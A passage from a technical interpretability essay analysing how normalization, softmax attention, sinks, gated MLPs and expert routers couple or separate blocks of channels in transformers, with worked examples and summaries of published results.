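−(yᵢ/(d r)) Σ yⱼ · e·xⱼ = −e·yᵢ · (1/d) Σ yⱼ² = −p·e·yᵢ,

where p is B's share of the total squared norm of the stream. Every term in the sum has the same sign, so none of them cancel. The number of channels has dropped out of the result. If B holds half of the squared norm, making it 10% larger cuts A's input by about 5%, whether the stream has four channels or twelve thousand.

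The formula −pe holds only for small changes. The exact factor is 1/√(1 − p + p(1 + e)²), which gives the 0.447 in the example for p = 0.5 and e = 2. Deleting B (e = −1) multiplies A's normalized input by 1/√(1 − p), an increase of 41% if B holds half of the squared norm, 5% if it holds a tenth, and 0.5% if it holds a hundredth. A researcher can therefore measure p to estimate roughly how much error a single normalization step would introduce, and compare that with a chosen tolerance. In a full model, normalization repeats before every attention and MLP layer, and each layer's altered output affects the scale at the next normalization.

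Normalizing each block separately removes this route. If A's channels are divided by a scale computed from A alone, their normalized values have zero derivative with respect to any channel of B. In the table above, h_A and h_B would equal 2 in every row, F would be 6, 8, 8 and 10, and the mixed difference would be zero. But the MLP would then receive no information about the blocks' relative size, which a shared scale preserves.

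### Mean subtraction and what folds into the weights

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of all channels before it divides. Raising one channel by 1 raises the mean by 1/d and so lowers every other centred channel by 1/d. The derivative gains one term:

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/σ)(δᵢⱼ − 1/d − yᵢyⱼ/d),

where σ is the standard deviation of the channels and y is again the normalized vector.

Mean subtraction is linear, so on its own it breaks isolation but not additivity, and it can be folded into the next weight matrix by subtracting each row's average from that row's entries. In the four-channel network, this changes the row for A's hidden unit from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the row for B's unit changes in the same way. The clusterability of the matrix drops from 1 to 0.5, which is chance level.

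This case is extreme because the non-zero weights in each row all have the same sign. A row such as (1, −1, 0, 0) already averages zero, so subtracting the mean would not change it. Still, anyone scoring a LayerNorm model for block structure should fold the mean subtraction into the weights first, because the raw weights may not show connections that the model uses.

The learned constants γ and β can also be folded into the next layer. The γ values rescale the columns of its matrix, which leaves every zero in place, and β only changes a bias. The division cannot be folded in, because the divisor depends on the input and has to be recomputed each time. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and adds that each component affects almost every later component in the model through the divisor.

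### A few very large channels

A block's influence depends on its share of the squared norm, and in trained transformers very few channels often account for much of that norm. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the inputs of LayerNorm layers in an image model. About 99% of the values fell in a range where the layer acts almost linearly, but a few channels held extreme values, some above 50 or below −50.

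When a stream is normalized, one very large channel makes ordinary blocks less sensitive to one another but makes all of them sensitive to the block that contains it. Suppose a stream has 4,096 channels, one of size 100 and the rest of size 1. The large channel contributes 10,000 of the total squared norm of 14,095, or 71%. Making it 10% larger shrinks the normalized values of all the other channels by about 7%. A block made up of half the ordinary channels contributes less than 15% of the squared norm, compared with about half if all the channels were the same size.

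*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* derives the same shrinkage for LayerNorm and RMSNorm in models that generate video. 

The 2026 paper also notes that each token has its own scale, so a large channel at one position rescales only that position.

Models may depend on this rescaling. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that channels with very large values combine with RMSNorm to rescale all the other features, and reports that removing these channels harms the model. When a learned gate was added to do the rescaling directly, the large channels became smaller and performance did not suffer. The paper does not explain why training needs the rescaling.

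The same channel can also dominate in many layers. In the small language models studied in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), one channel was the top outlier in 54% of layers at 160 million parameters and 92% at 290 million. Giving the larger model a protected part of the stream, used only to read out the answer, reduced a measure of the outlier's relative size from 28.3 to 7.0 but did not eliminate it.

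The scale also varies by position. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the vector at the first token is nearly ten times as long as those at other tokens. A block's share of the squared norm can therefore differ greatly between positions, so a value of p measured at one position may not apply at another.

### Self-repair through the final normalization

The last normalization in a transformer comes just before the logits, where it can distort ablation results. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They measured self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct next token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect on that logit.

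Self-repair was expected to come almost entirely from later heads and MLPs. But in the Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so a head in the last layer is followed only by the final normalization. Some of these heads showed self-repair too.

The reason follows from a short calculation. Let S be the scale in the original run and S′ the scale after the ablation. Write the original logit as x·u/S, where x is the final stream and u is the direction that the model reads for the correct token. The ablation adds some vector Δ to the stream, so the new logit is (x·u + Δ·u)/S′. The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale, is ΔDE = Δ·u/S. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives

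Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation removes that effect completely. If the scale shrinks from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02, the rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the head looks nearly 40% less important than it is. Measuring the difference between two logits has the same problem, because the rescaling stretches the difference too. Rushing and Nanda point out that a ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 logits by 0.2, which is considerable when a direct effect above 1 already counts as large for a head.

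Ablation usually shrinks the scale because a head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect. How often the ratio S/S′ exceeded 1 depended on what they put in place of the head's output:

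| Replacement for the head's output | Share of tokens with S/S′ above 1 |
|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Its average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Setting a head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. All three ablations gave similar ratios for one head in GPT-2 Small, so the choice of ablation does not always matter this much.

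Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across models and layers. They warn that this figure is evidence only that the effect exists and is not negligible. Self-repair varies so much between tokens that the plain average is meaningless, so they used only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. With that limit, the average could also be 30% if normalization more than replaced the head's effect on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the others. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

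Normalization is not the only cause of the repair, as the frozen-scale test on GPT-2 small's backup heads showed. But Rushing and Nanda's result changes how one should interpret an ablation. They first assumed that models repair themselves for a purpose, whereas this part of the repair looks like a by-product of dividing by a length that the ablation has changed.

### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

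If the division causes the coupling, removing it would make a model easier to separate into parts. Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, by replacing each token's standard deviation with a constant, the average over many tokens. The rest of LayerNorm is then linear and folds into the weights.

Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model beyond repair, so they were replaced one at a time as training continued. Giving the value path of each attention layer its own normalization, separate from the one for queries and keys, made training more stable. GPT-2 Small therefore needed 37 removals, starting with the normalizations before the MLPs, then those for queries and keys, then those for values, and then the final one. The removals ran from step 20 to step 104 of a 300-step run, with about half a million tokens per step.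 An extra training penalty encouraged the residual stream to have the same standard deviation at every position. An early version without this penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

The table compares the models' losses on OpenWebText, the dataset used for this training, with those of control models that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm. The last column gives the increase in loss over the original GPT-2 models on a filtered version of The Pile, another dataset.

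| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Increase | Increase on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

These increases are small, though longer training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, however, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three sequences caused this difference, and the median loss hardly changed. The three contained characters or combinations of characters missing from the new training data, and the loss on some of these tokens reached millions. Without normalization, nothing limits the model's logits when an unfamiliar input makes the residual stream vector very large.

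Kanavalau and colleagues removed many normalizations together by gradually turning each one into a fixed linear map during training, using a single setting that falls from 1 to 0. In small models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained from scratch on children's stories, removing every normalization except the last raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing the last one too brought the total increase to between 0.8% and 1.8% and made training more fragile. Without a final normalization, the model can lower its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly by making all its logits larger, so the researchers had to add a penalty that keeps the scale near a target.

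Keeping only the final normalization looks like a good compromise for studying blocks. Within the layers, blocks with exact zeros between them would no longer affect each other through a shared scale. They would share a scale only at the readout, where a researcher can record it as a single number. However, Kanavalau and colleagues did not train block-sparse models or test whether their method withstands the channels with very large values found in bigger models.

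Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 Small. Unlike GPT-2, the model uses a variant of ReLU in its MLPs and sparsemax in its attention, an alternative to softmax that can give positions a weight of exactly zero. After 5,000 further training steps, the loss on OpenWebText was 3.2056, only 0.0087 higher than with LayerNorm. The other changes had already raised the loss by 0.063 relative to ordinary GPT-2. The 0.0087 comes from a single run, and the extra training may have hidden part of the effect of removing LayerNorm.

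### Replacements that act on each channel separately

Blocks can also stay separate if the model keeps a nonlinear step but applies it to each channel on its own. Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues introduced, replaces normalization with

yᵢ = γᵢ tanh(αxᵢ) + βᵢ,

where α is a learned number shared by all channels. The tanh function is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so it leaves most values almost in proportion and compresses the extreme ones, as LayerNorm does in practice. Since α is fixed after training, yᵢ depends only on xᵢ. In the four-channel network, A's input would be the same whatever values B took.

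*SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely learned features interact, used this property in its toy language models. It used Dynamic Tanh instead of LayerNorm because calculating the derivative of every output of an MLP block with respect to every input would have required too much computation with LayerNorm.

Baroni and colleagues object that Dynamic Tanh still adds a nonlinear function that complicates interpretation. This is a bigger problem for separating components that share channels than for blocks that use different channels. With a tanh before the logits, each logit is a sum over channels, so two blocks with different channels contribute additively. Two attention heads that write to the same channel do not, because tanh applies to the sum of their outputs.

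Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. With Dynamic Tanh in place of RMSNorm, the training loss was 0.01 higher for the two smaller models and the same for the two larger ones. Tanh's compression is essential, because training broke down in image models when they replaced tanh with a linear function. This is consistent with the GPT-2 results, because Baroni and colleagues started from models that had already trained with normalization.

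Later work has looked for better functions of the same kind. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), Chen, Lu and colleagues chose the error function, another S-shaped curve, with a learned shift. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.94 with this function, the same as with LayerNorm, and 2.97 with Dynamic Tanh. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a different function that treats very large values more like normalization does.

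Verma (2026) reports less favourable results in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*. In a 64-million-parameter model, Dynamic Tanh lowered the validation loss by 27.3% with 1 million training tokens, where it limited memorization, but raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. At 3.78 billion parameters and 118 million tokens, the increase was 27.9%. In a LLaMA-style design, two of six runs failed to train, and Verma traced the failures to the gated MLP.

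All of these runs were short, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter, compared with 3 to 29 for Zhu and colleagues. Tuning may also explain part of the difference. Verma found that a larger α reduced the harm, and Zhu and colleagues found that language models need a carefully chosen starting value of α. For large models, the best evidence is that a replacement without any shared scale can match RMSNorm, but less reliably when training is short or poorly tuned.

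### How much of the difficulty comes from normalization?

Models without LayerNorm allow researchers to measure how much LayerNorm distorts standard methods. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, estimates a component's direct effect by dividing its output by the normalization scale from the original run and reading off the logits. The exact calculation subtracts the component's output from the final residual stream and recomputes the normalization.

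Baroni and colleagues compared the shortcut with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The shortcut's average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In the control model with extra training, it was 58%. Without LayerNorm it was 0%, because the shortcut is exact when the final step is linear.

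A small change in scale can produce an error this large. Suppose a logit is 10 and the shortcut gives a head's direct effect as 0.3. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.01, the remaining 9.7 grows to 9.797, so the true direct effect is only 0.203. The shortcut overstates the effect by 48% because it ignores a 1% change in scale. The comparison relies on deleting the head's output outright, which is the kind of ablation that changed the scale most in Rushing and Nanda's experiment. Replacing the output with a typical one would probably give a smaller error.

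Trained models also seem to use the shared scale. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, with large weights but a nearly uniform effect on all the logits. These neurons should have little direct influence on the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They can still affect how confident the prediction is by changing the scale that divides everything else. Baroni and colleagues found that replacing the activity of each of the top three with its average changed the loss in the original model but not in the version without LayerNorm.

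The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the silenced neurons are only part of the reason. For a researcher studying blocks, the neurons are a reason not to treat the shared scale as mere noise, because a model can use it to carry information between parts that share no weights.

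Removing LayerNorm did not make a second method, attribution patching, more accurate. Researchers can test which activations matter by copying an activation from one run into another and measuring the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates this change from the gradient, which is faster. Normalization seemed a likely cause of errors in the estimates, because lengthening the whole stream leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Baroni and colleagues tested the estimates on 480 prompts about who gave what to whom, like the one with Mary and John. Removing LayerNorm changed the accuracy by −0.026 on average across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

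Direct logit attribution covers only the last step, where normalization was the only nonlinearity. Attribution patching has to estimate effects through all the later layers, where the other nonlinearities, attention and the MLPs' activation functions, appear to cause most of the error. This evidence comes from one task in one small model, but Somani found a similar limit when trying to prove exact statements about a model's behaviour. Removing normalization simplified the proofs, but the products of queries and keys in attention remained the main obstacle.

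## What does softmax attention couple, and what does it leave separate?

Softmax attention, like normalization, divides by a shared total. For a single query position, write sⱼ for the score of position j. The weight on position i is

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and its derivative with respect to any score is

∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ = aᵢ(δᵢⱼ − aⱼ),

where δᵢⱼ is again 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For two different positions this equals −aᵢaⱼ, which is always negative, so raising one score takes weight away from every other position. Suppose three tokens have scores of (2, 0, 0). The first gets a weight of 0.787. If the second score rises to 2, the first token's weight falls to 0.468, although its own score has not changed.

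The ratio between two weights is exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), so it doesn't depend on any third position. In the example, the first token has 7.4 times the weight of the third both before and after the change. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) points out that the denominator shifts the logarithm of every weight by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. All the coupling therefore again passes through one number, the denominator, which is separate for each head and query position.

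This number can matter a lot when many positions compete. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to pick out the document that answers a query. The documents in its context cannot attend to one another, so each one's keys and values do not depend on what the others contain. The documents interact only where the query attends to all of them. With 500 documents, the part of layer 19's attention output that came from the relevant document was 0.91 times as large as the whole output. With 10,000 documents the figure was 0.01, but the whole output had shrunk by only 36% because contributions from irrelevant documents had replaced much of what was lost.

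Some of this decline came from irrelevant documents outscoring the relevant one, but the softmax denominator also contributed. With 2,500 documents, at least one head in the layer still gave the relevant document the top score for 51% of queries, but the relevant document's share of the output had already fallen to 0.19. Passing only the 256 top-scoring documents to the later layers raised the model's success rate with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 18.8%. A bracket-counting circuit discussed later also fails in long contexts.

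### Positions and blocks

Competition between positions does not by itself connect blocks of channels. If a head takes its queries, keys and values only from block A's channels and writes its output only to them, block B has no effect on the head and is not affected by it. The earlier proof of separation still holds when each nonlinearity takes its inputs from a single block rather than a single unit. Normalization aside, a model in which each head stays within one block is still a set of smaller transformers running in parallel, each with its own competition between positions.

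Blocks become coupled when one head draws on two of them, and this can happen without any weight between them. A score comes from multiplying the vectors at two positions by a query-key matrix. If that matrix is block-diagonal, the score is a sum, s = s_A + s_B, where s_A depends only on A's channels at the two positions and s_B only on B's. The weight before normalization is

exp(s_A + s_B) = exp(s_A) · exp(s_B),

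so contributions that add in the score multiply in the weight. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) relies on the same identity when it interprets a learned bias in the scores as a positive gate on each token.

In an example with four tokens, the first token matches the head's query in both blocks, the second only in A, the third only in B, and the fourth in neither. Each match adds 3 to that token's score.

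| Blocks that contribute to the score | Matches both | Matches A | Matches B | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| A | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| B | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.476 | 0.024 |
| A and B | 0.907 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.002 |

For the first token, the mixed difference is 0.907 − 0.476 − 0.476 + 0.250, or about 0.2. The interaction is clearer for the third token, where A's contribution lowers the token's weight by 0.23 when B is inactive and by 0.43 when B is active.

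Measuring logits instead of probabilities removes interactions like these at the model's output. This doesn't work inside an attention head, because later layers receive an average computed with the attention weights, not the scores themselves.

A head can also compute its scores from one block and its values from another. Its output is Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, the sum over positions of attention weight times value. Suppose the queries and keys use only A's channels, while the values come from B's channels and the output returns to them. If the query and key dimensions are assigned to A and the value dimensions to B, every matrix in the head can have a clusterability of 1, even though A controls which positions B receives information from.

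For example, let A shift the weights on two positions from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). If B's values are 1 at both positions, the output is 1 either way. If B's values are 1 and 5, the output rises from 1.4 to 4.6. The mixed difference is 3.2, but a test that used only the first pair of values would find no effect of A. Kerce and Fox's fully independent model has dense queries and keys, so it allows this kind of coupling.

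### How a head attends to nothing

Since the weights must sum to one, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no position is relevant. Many trained heads put most of it on one position, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

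Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need attention sinks for some tasks. In the task studied, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears and zero everywhere else. A single-layer model can do this with vanishing error only if it puts nearly all its weight on the first token at every position without the trigger. If it put weight on ordinary tokens there, it would have to map their values to zero, and then it would have nothing to average when the trigger appeared. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, solves the same task exactly with no weight on the first token.

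The task resembles what some heads in trained language models do. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code and nearly inactive on Wikipedia text.

Other models have a sink built in. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), each attention head in OpenAI's gpt-oss models has a learned score that can absorb weight but has no value vector. This adds a term exp(b) to the denominator. If Z is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the real tokens, each token's weight is its ordinary softmax weight multiplied by

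Z / (Z + exp(b)),

which is a sigmoid function of log Z − b. The head therefore behaves like an ordinary softmax head with a gate that closes when all the scores are low.

A sink of either kind weakens the competition between the remaining tokens. The derivative −aᵢaⱼ is a product of two weights, so it becomes very small when both are small. The table repeats the three-token example with different sinks:

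| Added to the denominator | Weight on token 1, scores (2, 0, 0) | Weight on token 1, scores (2, 2, 0) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.787 | 0.468 | 41% |
| exp(2) | 0.440 | 0.319 | 28% |
| exp(6) | 0.0179 | 0.0176 | 1.5% |

With a strong sink, the ordinary tokens hardly affect one another, but the head's output is also small. If the sink is a real token, its score depends on the query, so any block that contributes to the query can raise or lower the whole head's output. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that models use sinks to keep information at different positions from mixing too much, which fits this arithmetic.

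A built-in sink doesn't prevent dilution in long contexts. When Gollapudi and colleagues added one to their document-retrieval model, its success rate with 10,000 documents rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%. The sink adds a fixed term to the softmax denominator, which cannot increase the relevant document's weight, and the sum of the other terms still grows with the number of documents.

An attention sink does not always mean that a head is idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in image models, both with the same attention pattern. In one, the sink's value vector is less than a fifth as long as usual and the head adds almost nothing. In the other, the value vector has a normal length, so the head adds nearly the same vector at every position. Removing the sink's contribution changed the model's final representations in the second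 case but hardly at all in the first. Someone looking only at the attention weights could therefore mistake a head that sends one token's content to every position for one that does nothing.

### Why a head attends where it does

Treating the attention pattern as fixed makes a head much easier to analyse, because its output is then a linear function of its values. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, originally used this simplification. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, illustrate its limitation with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output, which indicates that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended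 to that earlier word, but does not explain why it attended there.

To find out, the researchers broke down the scores using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features, at the query and key positions. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features, and these terms add up to the score, apart from bias and error terms. In the heads that carried "Sally", the important terms reflected a search for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads made the model suggest generic aunt names instead. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, removing the feature from fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. Without freezing, the other heads had apparently compensated for the removal, as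 later layers did in the Hydra effect.

A variant of the prompt shows that contributions to a score can be almost separate in a real model. When the aunt is called Mary Sue, one term pairs "Mary" at the query with "the token after Mary" at the key, and another pairs the aunt-or-uncle feature with itself. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong terms that paired features across the two matches. The query-key interaction therefore looks close to block-diagonal in these features, but the exponential still makes the two contributions multiply in their effect on the weight on "Sue".

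Which heads carry information can matter as much as the information itself. When the model judged whether a banana is yellow or red, similar features of the word "banana" fed into both the "Yes" and the "No" answers. The answer depended on which heads attended to "banana", since one set did so when the stated color was right and another set did when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An analysis that treated the attention patterns as fixed would have missed this comparison, which is the central step in the computation.

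These methods explain scores better than they explain patterns. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that a position may win because something suppressed its rivals, and that they can find such effects only by manual inspection. The same limit applies to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), in which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts, so that each score becomes a sum over pairs of a query part and a key part. They state that this lets them study portions of the attention pattern in isolation. Strictly, that is true only of the score, because one pair's effect on the attention weights depends on what all the other pairs contribute. They suggest competition as a reason why one pair's effect on attention to punctuation reaches further back in some heads than in others.

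Their decomposition also suggests that heads are not natural modules. Ablating one query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query part had no distinguishable effect.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella replace the softmax with a linear measure, relative attention, which is one token's score minus the average score of the others. It is positive whenever the token gets more than an equal share of the attention weight. Because the measure is linear, they can divide it among the earlier components that produced it, but it ignores how the competing scores are distributed. Scores of (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −2) both give the first token a relative attention of 2, but softmax gives it a weight of 0.787 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second.

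### Attention without competition

Sigmoid attention removes the shared denominator. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, compute each weight separately as

aᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ + b))),

with b = −log n for a sequence of n tokens. With three tokens and a score of 2, the first token's weight is 0.711 whatever the other scores are.

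In language models, this worked about as well as softmax, though longer contexts required an extra step. The table gives average scores across a set of English benchmarks:

| Model size and context | Extra normalization | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 2,048 tokens | No | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 1 billion, 4,096 tokens | No | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| 1 billion, 4,096 tokens | Yes | 49.4 | 50.2 |
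| 7 billion, 4,096 tokens | Yes | 59.0 | 59.6 |

The extra step normalizes the output of the attention layer before adding it to the residual stream. It made training stable, but it also brings back a shared scale that depends on the summed contributions of all positions, so one token's contribution again affects the size of another's.

Sigmoid attention also leaves much of the coupling between blocks in place. If a score is a sum s_A + s_B, its sigmoid is still not a sum of separate functions of A and B. A block that sets the attention weights still controls what a head reads from a block that supplies the values. Removing the softmax denominator separates positions, but separating the blocks still requires each head to use only one block.

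More recent evidence on competition is mixed. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) trained models of single-cell biology under deliberately difficult conditions. The softmax version broke down between 40,000 and 60,000 steps, whereas the sigmoid version completed all 80,000. But *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) argues that competition is useful for retrieval. Linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less compute, cannot suppress a fairly good match when a better one exists. It can still achieve a low average loss. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, a 2-billion-parameter model with linear attention reached a loss of 1.933, compared with 1.964 for softmax attention and 1.926 for a mixture of the two. An average over all tokens may hide a weakness on the few that need exact retrieval.

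Gated attention keeps the softmax and gives each head another way to output almost nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a sigmoid function of the normalized stream at the query position. They tested about 30 variants, mainly in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its MLPs for each token. After 400 billion training tokens, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.761 with the best gate and 6.026 without a gate. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 60.8% with the gate and 58.8% without it. Adding a similar number of parameters as extra query heads instead reduced perplexity only to 5.953.

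The gate also largely removed the sinks, cutting the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A learned gate that did not depend on the input left it at 36.4%, which suggests that heads need to switch off for some inputs and not others. Gating helped most when the researchers extended the context beyond the length used in training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a long-context benchmark, and the ungated one 31.7, although the two were almost level at 32,000 tokens before the extension.

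Follow-up work has confirmed gating's effect on sinks more clearly than how much it improves performance. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating cut attention to the first token about 13-fold in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026), two gated designs lowered perplexity from 6.79 to 6.76 and 6.77, averaged over two runs each. Large models still use the design. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers use softmax attention and that all of those layers have this gate. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, however, gating removed the idle sinks but increased the number of sinks that broadcast information.

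Gating both helps and hinders separating blocks. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the gate leaves the softmax normalization unchanged and only scales each head's contribution. Almost all the attention weight is back on ordinary tokens, so the derivative −aᵢaⱼ implies that they should compete more strongly than they did beside a sink. The gate also creates a new connection, through which any block can scale the head's output unless the gate's weight matrix follows the same blocks as the head.

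### Probabilities at the output

Softmax also appears in the routers of mixture-of-experts models, which belong with gating, and at the model's output, where two blocks can interact even if they never affect the same logit. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens whose logits start at zero. Block A raises the logit of token 1 by 2, and block B raises the logit of token 2 by 2. The results for token 1 are:

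| Measure | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.333 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.468 | −0.09 |
| Log-probability | −1.10 | −0.24 | −2.24 | −0.76 | +0.62 |

B lowers token 1's probability without changing its logit, and the mixed difference has opposite signs when measured in probability and in log-probability. Measuring differences between logits again avoids the problem.

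The output softmax still couples the blocks during training, because the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token. If token 1 is correct, the gradient pushes its logit up with a strength of one minus its probability, which is 0.667 when neither block is active and 0.893 when only B is active. B therefore changes how strongly training adjusts A, even if the two blocks share no weights or logits.

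## When does gating tie separate blocks together?

Gating multiplies one value by another, so the effect of each factor depends on the size of the other. Most current language models do this inside every MLP. Hidden unit i of a gated MLP has the value

hᵢ = σ(gᵢ) · uᵢ, with g = W_gate x and u = W_up x,

where x is the normalized stream. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) defined several versions of this unit. SwiGLU, in which σ is the SiLU function, is still the most widely adopted, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. A simpler version, the bilinear MLP, leaves σ out, so that h = g · u.

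Suppose a bilinear unit's gate value g depends only on block A and its input value u only on block B. The unit multiplies g by u, as in the first section's example, where moving A from 1 to 2 and B from 1 to 3 gave a mixed difference of 2. For any such product, the mixed difference is (g′ − g)(u′ − u), which is zero only if g or u stays the same. Applying SiLU to the gate changes the example's result only slightly, to 2.06.

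Two such units show how a clusterability score can miss this. Channels 1 and 2 belong to A, channels 3 and 4 to B, and each row holds the weights into one hidden unit:

```
W_gate =  1 1 0 0        W_up =  0 0 1 1
          0 0 1 1                1 1 0 0
```

Each matrix has a clusterability of 1 when scored alone. The best division for W_gate puts the first hidden unit with A and the second with B, and the best division for W_up swaps them. If both matrices must use W_gate's division, W_up scores 0 because all of its weights cross between blocks.

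This example shows a problem with examining one matrix at a time, not a limitation of the weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a hidden unit as a single object with three weight vectors (gate, input and output). A graph that draws the unit as one node would show the link, because the node would have edges from both A and B. However, even this graph does not show whether the unit multiplies g and u or adds them. A unit that computed g + u would have the same edges but a mixed difference of zero.

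For bilinear MLPs, we can also tell from the weights whether gating ties two blocks together. Each output channel k is a sum of products of input channels, Σ Tₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, where Tₖᵢⱼ is the product of the gate weight from channel i, the input weight from channel j and the output weight to channel k, summed over all hidden units. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, analyse this three-dimensional array instead of the separate matrices. Blocks A and B contribute additively to channel k exactly when Tₖᵢⱼ + Tₖⱼᵢ = 0 for every channel i in A and j in B. With SiLU on the gate, the output is no longer a sum of pairwise products, so this test is not exact.

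Gating within one block does not couple it to other blocks. If a unit's gate and input weights act only on block A's channels and its output returns to those channels, the unit depends only on A, so the proof of separation still applies.

### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and gates each one as a whole. Its router is a matrix that turns the current stream into one score per expert. For each token, only the k experts with the highest scores run. The layer adds Σ wᵢEᵢ(x) to the stream, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and wᵢ is a weight computed from the scores.

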